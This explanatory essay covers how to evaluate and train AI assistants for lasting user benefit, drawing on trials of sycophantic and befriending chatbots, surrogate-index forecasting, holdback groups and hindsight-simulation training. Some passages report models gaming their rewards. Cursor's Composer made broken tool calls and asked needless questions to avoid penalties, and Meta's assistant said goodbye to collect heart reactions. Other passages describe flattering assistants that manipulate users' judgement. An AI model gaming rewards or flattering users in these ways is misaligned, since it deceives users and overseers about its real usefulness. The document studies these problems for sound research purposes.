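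The study had only eight participants, all regular users of AI, so we can learn very little about anyone else from the results. Of the five qualities tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one significant result. The 71 pairs of ratings aren't 71 independent pieces of evidence, because they came from only eight people. Clarity fell 29 times and never rose, yet its p-value was 0.068, which suggests that a few people accounted for all the falls.

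Ratings can also drift downwards by chance. A first rating of five can only stay the same or fall, so if people start near the top of the scale, most of their random changes will be downwards. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no group who rated an answer twice without acting on it, so they can't separate this drift from the effect of experience. The study still shows that a company could collect later ratings during ordinary use, and that some people revise their opinions within two days.

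### When the winner loses the second vote

BITE's users rated single answers, but companies often want to choose between two. Suppose 1,000 people compare answers from versions A and B, and 600 prefer A. After acting on the advice, a quarter of A's supporters (150 people) switch to B, and a tenth of the 400 who preferred B (40 people) switch to A.

A's later votes = 600 − 150 + 40 = 490

A's win rate falls from 60% to 49%, so a company that relied on the first vote would release the version that most people end up liking less. Only 19% of people changed their minds, but the result reversed because A's supporters were much more likely to do so. If a quarter of each side had switched, A would still have won with 55% of the vote.

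Some people will vote differently the second time for no particular reason, so the company also needs a group that votes twice without using the advice in between. If a tenth of each side switches in that group, A would end up with 580 votes out of 1,000. Acting on the advice would then explain 90 of the 110 votes that A lost.

This design is flawed because people usually act on the answer they chose, so they find out what is wrong with that answer but not with the other one. If both versions fail equally often, A will lose more votes than B because more people tried it, and its lead will shrink. The company can avoid this by giving each person one of the two answers at random, regardless of which they preferred, and comparing how well the answers worked.

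### Feeling faster and being faster

People can still be wrong about an assistant after weeks of using it. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found this in a trial of 16 software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers listed real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI.

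The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they thought it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. If a company had surveyed them afterward, it would have recorded a false time saving of about 20%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers also used tools from early 2025 on code they knew extremely well. METR (2025) thought the more reliable lesson was that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI".

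METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the method. More developers refused to take part this time because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

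METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by then, and that its estimates are too low because the trial did not include the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

A trial that assigns people to assistants for weeks can measure results without relying on anyone's memory. Researchers measure the outcome at the start, assign people at random, let them use the assistant, and measure the outcome again. They then compare the groups as originally assigned.

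In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to four groups for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the fourth had none. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

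People who used the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them, as earlier experiments with single conversations would suggest. Over the three weeks, however, they were less satisfied with their contact with other people than the neutral group was, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation. They were also more inclined to treat the assistant as an alternative to friends and family for advice.

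The groups using the sycophantic and neutral assistants spent about as much time with other people as each other, and they didn't clearly differ in how well they felt other people understood them, in intellectual humility or in general mood. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to measure social satisfaction only as an exploratory outcome, so another trial should confirm that result before anyone relies on it. The trial also compared two assistants, so it doesn't show whether people using the sycophantic one were worse off than they would have been with no assistant.

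A company might reply that it can offer several styles and let people choose the one that suits them. In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabeled, and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. They hadn't taken part in the three-week trial, so we don't know whether the people who choose flattery are the ones it would leave less satisfied.

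### Liking less and wanting more

The four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues shows why a study's length matters. Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to have more). The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

After the first session, the versions of the model that tried to befriend people scored 11 points higher for being engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that kept their distance. By the twentieth session the lead was only 4 points, because ratings of the befriending versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the distant ones had risen by 0.19. If both trends had continued, the lead would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions.

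Wanting moved in the opposite direction. People with the befriending versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. Their desire for future AI companionship was also 5.8 points higher. Among all participants, 23% came to want the model more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that this group would gain one person for every 23 people given the befriending versions instead of the distant ones.

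The researchers found no benefit from the increased desire for AI companionship, since the befriending versions made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues also ran a parallel trial in which 1,506 people used the model only once. A month later, the befriending versions had no detectable effect on how much those people wanted AI companionship, so a single-session test would have missed the increase.

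### Voice, text and daily use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other large four-week trial, run by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

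After adjusting for daily use, the researchers found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic. The expressive voice made no clear difference to how much people socialised.

Adjusting for time spent makes these results harder to use. People assigned to the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, while those assigned to text typed for 4.4, so the assignment changed how long they spent. If a voice makes people talk longer, and longer conversations make them lonelier, adjusting for time hides part of the voice's effect. A company deciding whether to launch a voice would need the unadjusted difference between the groups, since its customers won't all talk for the same number of minutes.

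Fang and colleagues didn't control how long participants talked to ChatGPT, so the link they found between heavy use and worse outcomes is only a correlation. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so they can't tell whether ChatGPT or the season caused the drop.

### Following advice and feeling better

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether people act on an assistant's advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group.

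People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, but by the follow-up there was no difference in wellbeing. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. At the follow-up, users who got this personalized advice reported slightly higher wellbeing than those who got generic advice, but no higher than the hobby group. The trial covers a single conversation, so it can't show what months of advice would do.

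On a five-point scale, people who followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt about one point higher than people who didn't, but the gap was just as large in the control group, where people had talked about hobbies. Without that comparison, the gap could have been taken as evidence that the advice helped. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. Between 6% and 8% of people got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety, but the rates were similar in every group, so they don't suggest that the advice caused harm.

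### Gains at work

The clearest gains so far are in work with measurable output. Becker and colleagues reviewed earlier coding experiments in which AI made people 21% and 56% faster, and workplace studies in which output rose by 14% to 51%. They point out that the coding tasks were artificial. The workplace studies counted things such as lines of code, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done.

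METR has since tried a design that avoids both the refusals and the guesswork. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone spent up to eight hours making the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with one task, but it shows that a new version can bring a large gain, measured without relying on anyone's impressions.

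Some of a gain like this can be lost before it reaches the employer. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review each change and sent more changes back. Because the firms chose when to adopt the tools, this evidence is weaker than a trial's, but it covers far more work.

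None of these studies tested whether the developers had become better at their jobs. To measure that, researchers would have to give them a later task without AI, just as a trial of AI tutoring would have to include an exam that students take without the assistant.

### Choosing an outcome

An evaluator should choose the main outcome before the trial starts. If they look through twenty outcomes afterwards, one will probably favour the new version by chance. The main outcome should also be something the assistant can't improve just by being pleasant.

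| Use of the assistant | Outcome to measure | When to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | Marks in a test without the assistant | On the exam date and again a month later |
| Programming | Working features, including time for review and repairs | After a full release cycle |
| Advice about a relationship | How the person thinks the relationship is going | Several weeks after they act |
| Companionship | Loneliness and contact with other people | Over months, including some time without the assistant |

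Suppose students using version A score 85% on practice questions, 62% in the exam and 55% in a test a month later. Students using version B score 74%, 68% and 64%. A company that compared practice scores would choose A, even though a bookkeeping student like Martin would be better off with B.

When people use AI for work, an evaluator also has to decide whether to measure speed or value. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of how many times more valuable the work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. A researcher might use AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may not matter much. Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR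 could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

### Choosing a comparison

A company can compare a new assistant with no AI, to learn whether it helps at all, or with the current version, to learn whether to replace that version. The second comparison is usually more practical because people who rely on AI may refuse to give it up, as METR found, but are more likely to accept either of two assistants.

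Groups being compared need the same amount of practice with a model. In a Google DeepMind trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One model had access to earlier conversations, one had a summary of a questionnaire about the user, and one had no information about the user. How useful, competent and close the model seemed depended more on repeated use than on the information it had. If everyone had used the model with a memory, and the researchers had compared the first day with the fifth, they might have credited the memory with changes that also happened without it.

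Researchers also have to protect the people who get the worse assistant. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people, noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, and changed its instructions. Luettgau and colleagues used a second model to catch harmful messages before anyone saw them. These precautions are right, but they mean a trial may test a safer product than the one on sale.

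### How many people, and for how long

Akbulut and colleagues calculated that they needed about 380 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Detecting a difference half the size takes four times as many people. By the same standard, a study would need about 855 people per group to detect the 0.20 difference that Ibrahim and colleagues found, and 9,500 to detect a difference of 0.06.

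The cost rises just as quickly. Google DeepMind paid about $56 to each person who completed the questionnaire and all five sessions. At that rate, two groups of 9,500 would cost more than $1 million for a trial of only five days. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily afford that, but a school choosing a tutoring tool can't, so it should look only for large differences.

Measuring everyone at the start reduces the number of participants a trial needs. Kirk and colleagues detected a 0.06 difference in emotional health with 2,028 people, partly because they could adjust for how each person had been doing before the trial. The result was only just significant, so even that trial was barely large enough.

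A trial has to continue until the outcome can occur, which for Martin means at least until his exam on 25 April. It should also measure the outcome more than once. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the shift towards asking the assistant for advice appeared early and lasted for all three weeks, whereas in the British trial the befriending versions lost most of their lead within a month. With only a final measurement, the researchers could not have known whether an effect was fading or stable.

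### Counting the people who drop out

Suppose a company assigns 1,000 students to each of two versions and later asks whether they passed their exam. With version A, 800 reply and 480 of them passed (60%). With version B, 900 reply and 513 of them passed (57%). Version A has the higher pass rate among students who replied, but fewer of its students replied. If none of the students who didn't reply passed, the true rates would be 48% for A and 51.3% for B.

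The best remedy is to find some of the missing students, for example by phoning a random 50 from each group and offering to pay them for a short answer. If 40% of A's missing students and 50% of B's had passed, the totals would be 560 and 563 out of 1,000, and the apparent advantage would disappear.

The published trials handle missing participants differently. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 84.3% of the people with an assistant completed all 12 sessions. The researchers kept everyone in their original group and used a statistical model to account for missing answers. That works if people who left would have answered much like similar people who stayed. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a daily session, so everyone in the results had five days of use, but this could remove the people who liked the assistant least. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants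 for the follow-up, so missing participants could have changed the result only a little.

No calculation can recover data on people or tasks that never entered the trial. Developers in METR's trial withheld some tasks before they could be randomly assigned, so METR has no record of how long those tasks would have taken with or without AI.

### Including long-standing users

Most of these trials gave people an assistant for the study, and Ibrahim and colleagues cleared the chat history after every conversation. The trials therefore show how people respond when they start using an unfamiliar assistant. Someone with two years of saved projects and settled habits might respond differently.

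A company can randomly select people whose accounts are more than a year old, move half of them to the new version with their history intact, and keep the rest on the current version. It should do the same separately for newer accounts. Suppose the new version raises exam marks by 3 points for people in their first year of use and lowers them by 2 for everyone else. A trial in which 80% of participants are newcomers would show an average gain of 2 points. If newcomers make up only 30% of the company's users, the average effect across all users would be a loss of half a point.

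Some long-standing users will want their old version back. The company can let them return to it, as long as it still counts them in their assigned group. If the new version raises marks by 5 points and a fifth of the group goes back, the difference between the groups will be about 4 points. That understates the new version's effect on people who use it, but it's a fair estimate of the effect of releasing it while keeping the old one available.

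### Protecting privacy

A company has to ask about someone's life or watch part of it to learn what happened after a conversation. BITE stores the user's browsing record on their own computer. When an email triggers the second rating, the user sees the period between the conversation and the email and decides whether to share the relevant browsing from it. Most participants were comfortable with this, though three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. After the Google DeepMind trial, the researchers explained its purpose and offered to delete participants' questionnaires, messages and ratings.

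These choices also affect the results. Someone whose message ended a friendship may be less willing to share what happened than someone who booked a good hotel, so the missing data could make the assistant look better than it is. A company can reduce this problem by asking everyone for very little. To compare two versions of a tutoring assistant, it needs to know which version a student used, roughly when they joined and what mark they got. It can ask a smaller group of volunteers for their conversations and browsing history to work out why one version did better.

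## Predicting long-run benefit and training for it

A trial that runs until Martin's exam takes about two months, and an AI company may want to release another version before the marks arrive. The company can forecast the result from early measurements. It can also train the assistant on people's later judgements, or on predictions of them, so that training rewards a pleasing first impression less. Both approaches need an early signal that still predicts lasting benefit after the company starts optimising for that signal.

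### Forecasting from several early measures

A surrogate measure is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. Cancer researchers use tumour size this way because survival takes years to observe. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several such measures into one forecast.

Their method needs records of past users that include both the early measures and the later outcome. From these records, the company works out the average outcome for people with a given set of early measures:

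surrogate index = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*]

Here *Y* is the later outcome, such as an exam mark, *S* is the set of early measures, *X* is what the company knew about the person before the trial, and E means the average. The company then calculates the index for everyone in a new trial. The predicted effect is the average index among people who got the new version minus the average among people who kept the old one.

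If the outcome rises in a straight line with each early measure, this becomes

predicted effect = sum of (weight of each measure × the new version's effect on that measure).

Suppose past students scored 2 marks higher in the exam for each extra day they used the assistant in their first week. If a new version raises use from 3 days to 3.5, the predicted effect is 2 × 0.5, or 1 mark.

The forecast is right only under certain conditions. The company must assign the versions at random, or adjust for whatever determined who got which version. Past users and trial users with the same early measures must go on to get similar results, which may not happen if the past users were students and the trial users want advice about a divorce. The most demanding condition is surrogacy, which requires the new version to affect the exam mark only through the early measures. *The Proximal Surrogate Index*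 (2026) explains that once we know someone's early measures, knowing which version they used should not help us predict their result any better.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where nine years of results were available. The programme had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those years. Someone who looked only at employment in the first 18 months would have estimated 11.7 points, which was too high because the early gains faded. The researchers built the index from employment, earnings and welfare records in three other places. It predicted 6.1 points from the same 18 months, but only 1.1 points with three months of data. The method worked well with enough early data, but the researchers needed the nine-year results to find out how much was enough.

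Companies have used the index too. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's forecasts with the revenue a business received over 18 months. After the first month, the two estimates of the effect were indistinguishable. An AI company could probably forecast its revenue this way, but forecasting benefit to users would require records of past benefit, which few companies collect.

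### How a flattering update breaks the forecast

Past students who came back more often did better in the exam partly because they practised more. An update that makes the AI more flattering can bring students back for the praise instead. It could raise first-week use by half a day even if the extra visits include no useful practice and students take fewer corrections seriously.

| | Old version | Flattering version |
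|---|---|---|
| Days used in the first week | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Predicted exam mark | 56 | 57 |
| Actual exam mark | 56 | 54.5 |

The company expects a gain of 1 mark but gets a loss of 1.5. Among students who used the assistant on the same number of days, those with the flattering version score 2.5 marks lower, so surrogacy fails. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a similar case of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

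The weight of 2 marks a day may have been wrong from the start, because keen students both use the assistant more and pass more exams. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an industry workshop expected this problem on most platforms, since people with more free time tend to be more active both now and later. The paper cites a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, the music service, in which forecasts from ordinary user records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

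Adding another early measure can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which raises clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. A sales forecast that uses time spent on the seller's website as well as clicks should be less biased. After a week, a tutoring company could give students a short quiz to take without the assistant. Suppose that, with the quiz included, each extra day is worth 0.5 marks and each quiz point another 0.5, and that the flattering version lowers quiz scores by 3.5 points. The predicted effect is then (0.5 × 0.5) − (0.5 × 3.5), or −1.5 marks, which is correct. But the quiz helps only because it measures the harm that flattery does here, and it wouldn't detect other harms, such as damage to a friendship.

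Until the exam marks are available, the company can't test whether surrogacy holds, but it can report a range. Athey and colleagues show that if the version changes the mark by no more than *c* among students with the same early measures, the true effect is within *c* of the forecast. With a forecast of +1 and *c* at 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 1.5, which excludes the true loss. With *c* at 3, the range is −2 to 4, which includes the loss but is too wide to show whether the version helps or hurts. After the exam, the company can check whether students with the new version did worse than other students with the same early measures.

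### More searches from worse results

In a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, two of the company's main measures improved because the product had got worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a fault gave some users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because they clicked on more advertisements when the ordinary results were so bad.

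Kohavi and colleagues split the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session

In a test, the company decides how many users see each version, so that number doesn't measure quality. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Searches per session can rise because people aren't finding what they need, or fall because they have given up. The researchers therefore concluded that Bing should mainly try to increase sessions per user, since satisfied people come back. Suppose a fault cuts a user's sessions from 10 to 9 a month but raises searches per session from 2 to 2.5. The user's total searches rise from 20 to 22.5 despite the fault, which can be detected from the drop in sessions.

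Message counts for an AI assistant are as ambiguous as search counts, because a bad answer often leads to another question. Session counts are a better measure, and a later Bing experiment supports using them. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, people worked harder on their searches but gradually came back less often. They could tell that they weren't finding what they wanted. A person who gets flattering advice may think it is exactly what they wanted, so their return visits might never fall.

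### Google's advertisements and what people learn

Google faced a related problem with search advertising. Showing more ads brings in more money in a short test, but people can learn to ignore them. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) measured this learning and tried to predict it from early data.

To isolate what people had learned, Google showed two groups different advertising for several weeks or months, then showed both the same advertising. This is much like the staggered releases that help to detect novelty effects. To get results before the end of the experiment, Google also showed the new advertising to a different set of people each day. These people had seen the old advertising for a long time and saw the new advertising for only one day. Google compared them with the group that had been seeing the new advertising throughout.

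People's willingness to click depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen or clicked before. The researchers used early measures of quality to predict the lasting effect on clicking, and Google halved the number of advertisements in mobile search. The Unofficial Google Data Science blog describes the result as good for both users and the business.

But Google had very little data for its predictions, because each long study usually took about three months. A complicated model could have fitted so few results by chance, so the researchers preferred simple ones they could interpret. They also found it much harder to predict the effects of changing the page's design than of changing the advertisements. An AI company that can forecast the effects of faster answers shouldn't assume it can forecast the effects of a new personality.

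Google had a financial reason to act because poor advertisements eventually led users to click less. An AI company has the same reason to reduce flattery only if users come to distrust the flattery and use the product less.

### How often early results point the wrong way

Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. At Netflix, researchers looked back at 200 tests and found that 95% would have led to the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Participants also thought it was often hard to find a better predictor than the early effect on the measure the company cares about.

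This is good evidence for companies that rely on short tests, but it concerns the companies' own goals, such as daily users, and at Netflix the later result came after only two months. It does not show that early data predicts whether people are better off. Sigerson and colleagues add that little systematic evidence is publicly available on how effects change over time.

One exception participants named was a change to how a platform judges the quality of what it shows. The table includes two examples from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) and one from Sigerson and colleagues.

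| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts for some users with fewer measures of quality, such as one for clickbait | More activity after a month, with about 0.4% more posts viewed | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
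| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

A flattering answer is more like clickbait than like a faster page, so early results for flattery may also be misleading. No AI company has published a test long enough to settle this.

Quick reactions still contain useful information. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram replaced most of their usual ranking with chronological order in 2020, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Platforms did best by their own measures when they combined predicted reactions with quality scores or surveys. But changes in ranking rarely affected wellbeing enough for an ordinary test to detect. Denton and colleagues object that even platforms that moved from clicks to "long-term value" mostly defined that value as retention, which can rise along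 with addiction or isolation.

### Keeping a group on the old version

A company can release a new version to nearly everyone and keep a small random group on the old one for months, which lets it measure long-run effects instead of forecasting them. At least seven platforms run single-feature tests that last three months or longer, according to Sigerson and colleagues.

The extra time matters most for measures such as daily users. On social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on daily users. If the remaining effect keeps halving each month, a one-week test detects about 15% of the total and a three-month test about 88%.

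A comparison group can also reveal gradual drift that tests against the previous version miss. If each of three updates raises the share of flattering answers by 2 percentage points, the share would end up 6 points higher than in a group that kept the original version. This comparison wouldn't show which updates caused the increase, so the company would still need to test them separately.

This is practical for a large company, since one in a thousand of 500 million users is half a million people. The company has to keep the old model running, and it should give the comparison group any urgent safety fixes. It also has to keep some tests running even when the early results are dramatic. Teams usually end those tests quickly, so a company's long tests tend to cover changes with modest effects and are a poor basis for predicting large effects.

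### Rating an answer after its consequences

A company can use later results to train an assistant as well as to choose between finished versions. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed a method called RLHS, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which doesn't require waiting for real results:

1. The assistant answers a request.
2. A model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result.
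3. A rater judges the answer after seeing the simulated consequences.
4. Training makes highly rated answers more likely.

The main example is a shopping assistant. A customer wants a television with a particular feature, and the assistant falsely implies that one has it. A rater who sees only the conversation may be pleased. In RLHS, the rater also sees the customer take the television home and find the feature missing. AI models acted as the raters during training. Assistants trained on immediate ratings satisfied customers more at first but left them worse off, while assistants trained with RLHS served them better. A study with human participants supported the result.

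The researchers argue that the method can help even if the assistant's own model of the world generates the consequences, because the rater no longer has to rely on expectations the answer created. But a simulation can be wrong. The simulated shop could check whether a television had the feature, but nobody can look up how a quarrel will end. Suppose an angry message leads to a reconciliation 30% of the time and a calm one 60%. If the simulation shows the angry message working 80% of the time, raters will favour it, and training will teach the assistant to recommend it. A company should therefore compare simulated results with what real users report weeks later, separately for each kind of advice.

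Anderson and colleagues describe three other ways to train for later outcomes. The one that needs the fewest resources is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A company could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. This model is another form of surrogate index, so a flattering assistant could make it fail in the same way. The method that needs the most resources compares whole conversations by their real outcomes and favours those that people regret less.

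### Rewarding code that people keep

In programming, companies can automatically collect a later signal, such as whether people keep the code. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses this signal to train its coding model, Composer. According to Daily Dose of DS, the company described the method in March 2026. Cursor turns data from people using the current model into rewards, based for example on whether they kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied message, and then updates the model. The cycle takes about five hours.

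Cursor reports that in an A/B test, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied messages fell by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which alone may have improved people's mood.

When a programmer keeps an edit, that is a better sign of usefulness than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has usually had some chance to run the code. But Cursor trains each version of its model almost entirely on data from that version and replaces it within hours, so most edits can have lasted only a few hours when the reward is assigned. An error that appears on next month's invoices would come too late to affect the reward.

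daily.dev reports that the model also learned to make broken tool calls (faulty requests to other software) to escape negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. To see why, suppose a kept edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1, and a reply without an edit earns 0. If the model has a 40% chance of getting a task right, attempting it earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2 points, so asking a question is better. If the company deducted 0.3 points for every question, attempting the task would be better, but the model would then also avoid questions it ought to ask.

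A longer delay would catch more errors, but it would slow training and wouldn't remove this problem. People also keep bad code because they haven't read it, or because other code now depends on it.

### The argument for training on wellbeing

AI companies can check whether users keep the code a model writes, but they have no equally convenient signal for advice about relationships and hard decisions. Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should train and evaluate at least one widely available mode for long-term wellbeing, and keep the ordinary mode for work such as coding and summaries.

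They illustrate the need with someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest likes them. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but repeated over several weeks, it can stop the person from facing the situation. Rating any single reply would not reveal this.

Denton and colleagues argue more broadly that repeated use can change people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control over their lives, and that training should account for these changes. They don't want to discard immediate preferences, and they acknowledge that carefully designed AI tutoring can help people learn and that companion apps can reduce loneliness for some. They also accept that training is only one cause of the harms they describe.

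Trials lasting several weeks support only part of this argument. People who used a sycophantic assistant for three weeks became less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one, but their general mood didn't clearly differ. This supports training against flattery more than it supports training for overall wellbeing.

Some people would rather solve the problem through product design, such as break reminders or a choice of personality. Anderson and colleagues reply that such features will have to keep counteracting a model that has learned to seek approval. OpenAI's response to the April 2025 update is consistent with this, since the company first changed the model's instructions but still withdrew the model.

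### Who decides what is good for users

A company that trains for wellbeing has to decide what wellbeing is, and many users won't want OpenAI or Google to do that for them. Anderson and colleagues would make the mode optional, let users overrule it, and have them tell the assistant what role to play. A "concierge" would carry out requests, a "collaborator" would help the user think, and a "coach" would challenge them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement. They admit that default settings and labels would still influence people, and they want outsiders to be able to check those too.

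Existing training already treats approval as the goal, so it isn't neutral either. A company can also avoid much of the problem of defining a good life by asking users for a specific aim. If Martin says he wants to pass his exam without help, the assistant can refuse to do his practice questions for him.

Making the mode optional protects users' freedom, but the people who need it may not choose it. When 500 people tried three versions of an assistant, more than half chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The people who choose to be challenged may already be good at taking criticism, so a company that compared them with other users could overestimate the mode's benefit. The company should instead offer the mode to a random group and compare everyone in that group with everyone who didn't get the offer.

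### Weak signals and surveillance

Wellbeing depends on much more than an assistant. Denton and colleagues point out that a change in wellbeing is hard to attribute to one behaviour of a model, and that diaries and repeated surveys are difficult to run on a large scale.

Suppose a change in how an AI model answers students' questions raises their exam pass rate from 50% to 51%. A trial would need about 39,000 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the same change raised the share of thumbs-up ratings from 50% to 55%, about 1,600 ratings per group would be enough. A large company can collect enough exam results to compare a few finished versions of a model. Training on those results would be much harder, because the company would struggle to learn from them which of thousands of individual replies had helped.

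Collecting the results could also become intrusive. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies ask only volunteers, collect as little as possible and protect their privacy. They add that companies already train on measures such as engagement, whose long-term effects nobody checks. That is a fair reply to people who defend current practice, but the new data could still do harm. Under the proposal, the assistant would watch for signs such as growing distress, lost sleep and repeated requests for reassurance. The company would then be tracking people's mental health, and advertisers or courts might later want the records. Follow-up surveys carry less risk, because a person can decline to answer.

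### Gaming a wellbeing score

Any score can become misleading once a company trains a model to raise it. Training for heart reactions taught Meta's assistant to say goodbye, and training Composer on whether users kept its edits taught it to ask questions. Sigerson and colleagues report a workshop participant's example of a team that has found that use on day 7 predicts use on day 60. The team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise use on day 7, but that use would no longer show that people were likely to stay.

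An assistant rewarded when users report few regrets could learn to recommend only safe choices. It could also persuade users that a bad decision had been right, much as a flattering assistant does now. Asking them again after another month might not reveal this, because the persuasion would have changed their judgement.

Anderson and colleagues suggest training for several goals at once, including truthfulness and the user's control over their own life, with limits on behaviour such as manipulation and unjustified agreement. This makes cheating harder, since an assistant that hides a user's mistake should lose points for truthfulness. But that penalty depends on how well the company can detect dishonesty, and someone still has to decide how much each goal counts.

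The company can also keep some outcomes out of training and measure them in a random sample of users, including people who stayed on the old version. If reported regret falls after three updates but users pass no more exams and settle no more quarrels than people on the old version, the assistant has probably learned to influence what people say about their decisions.
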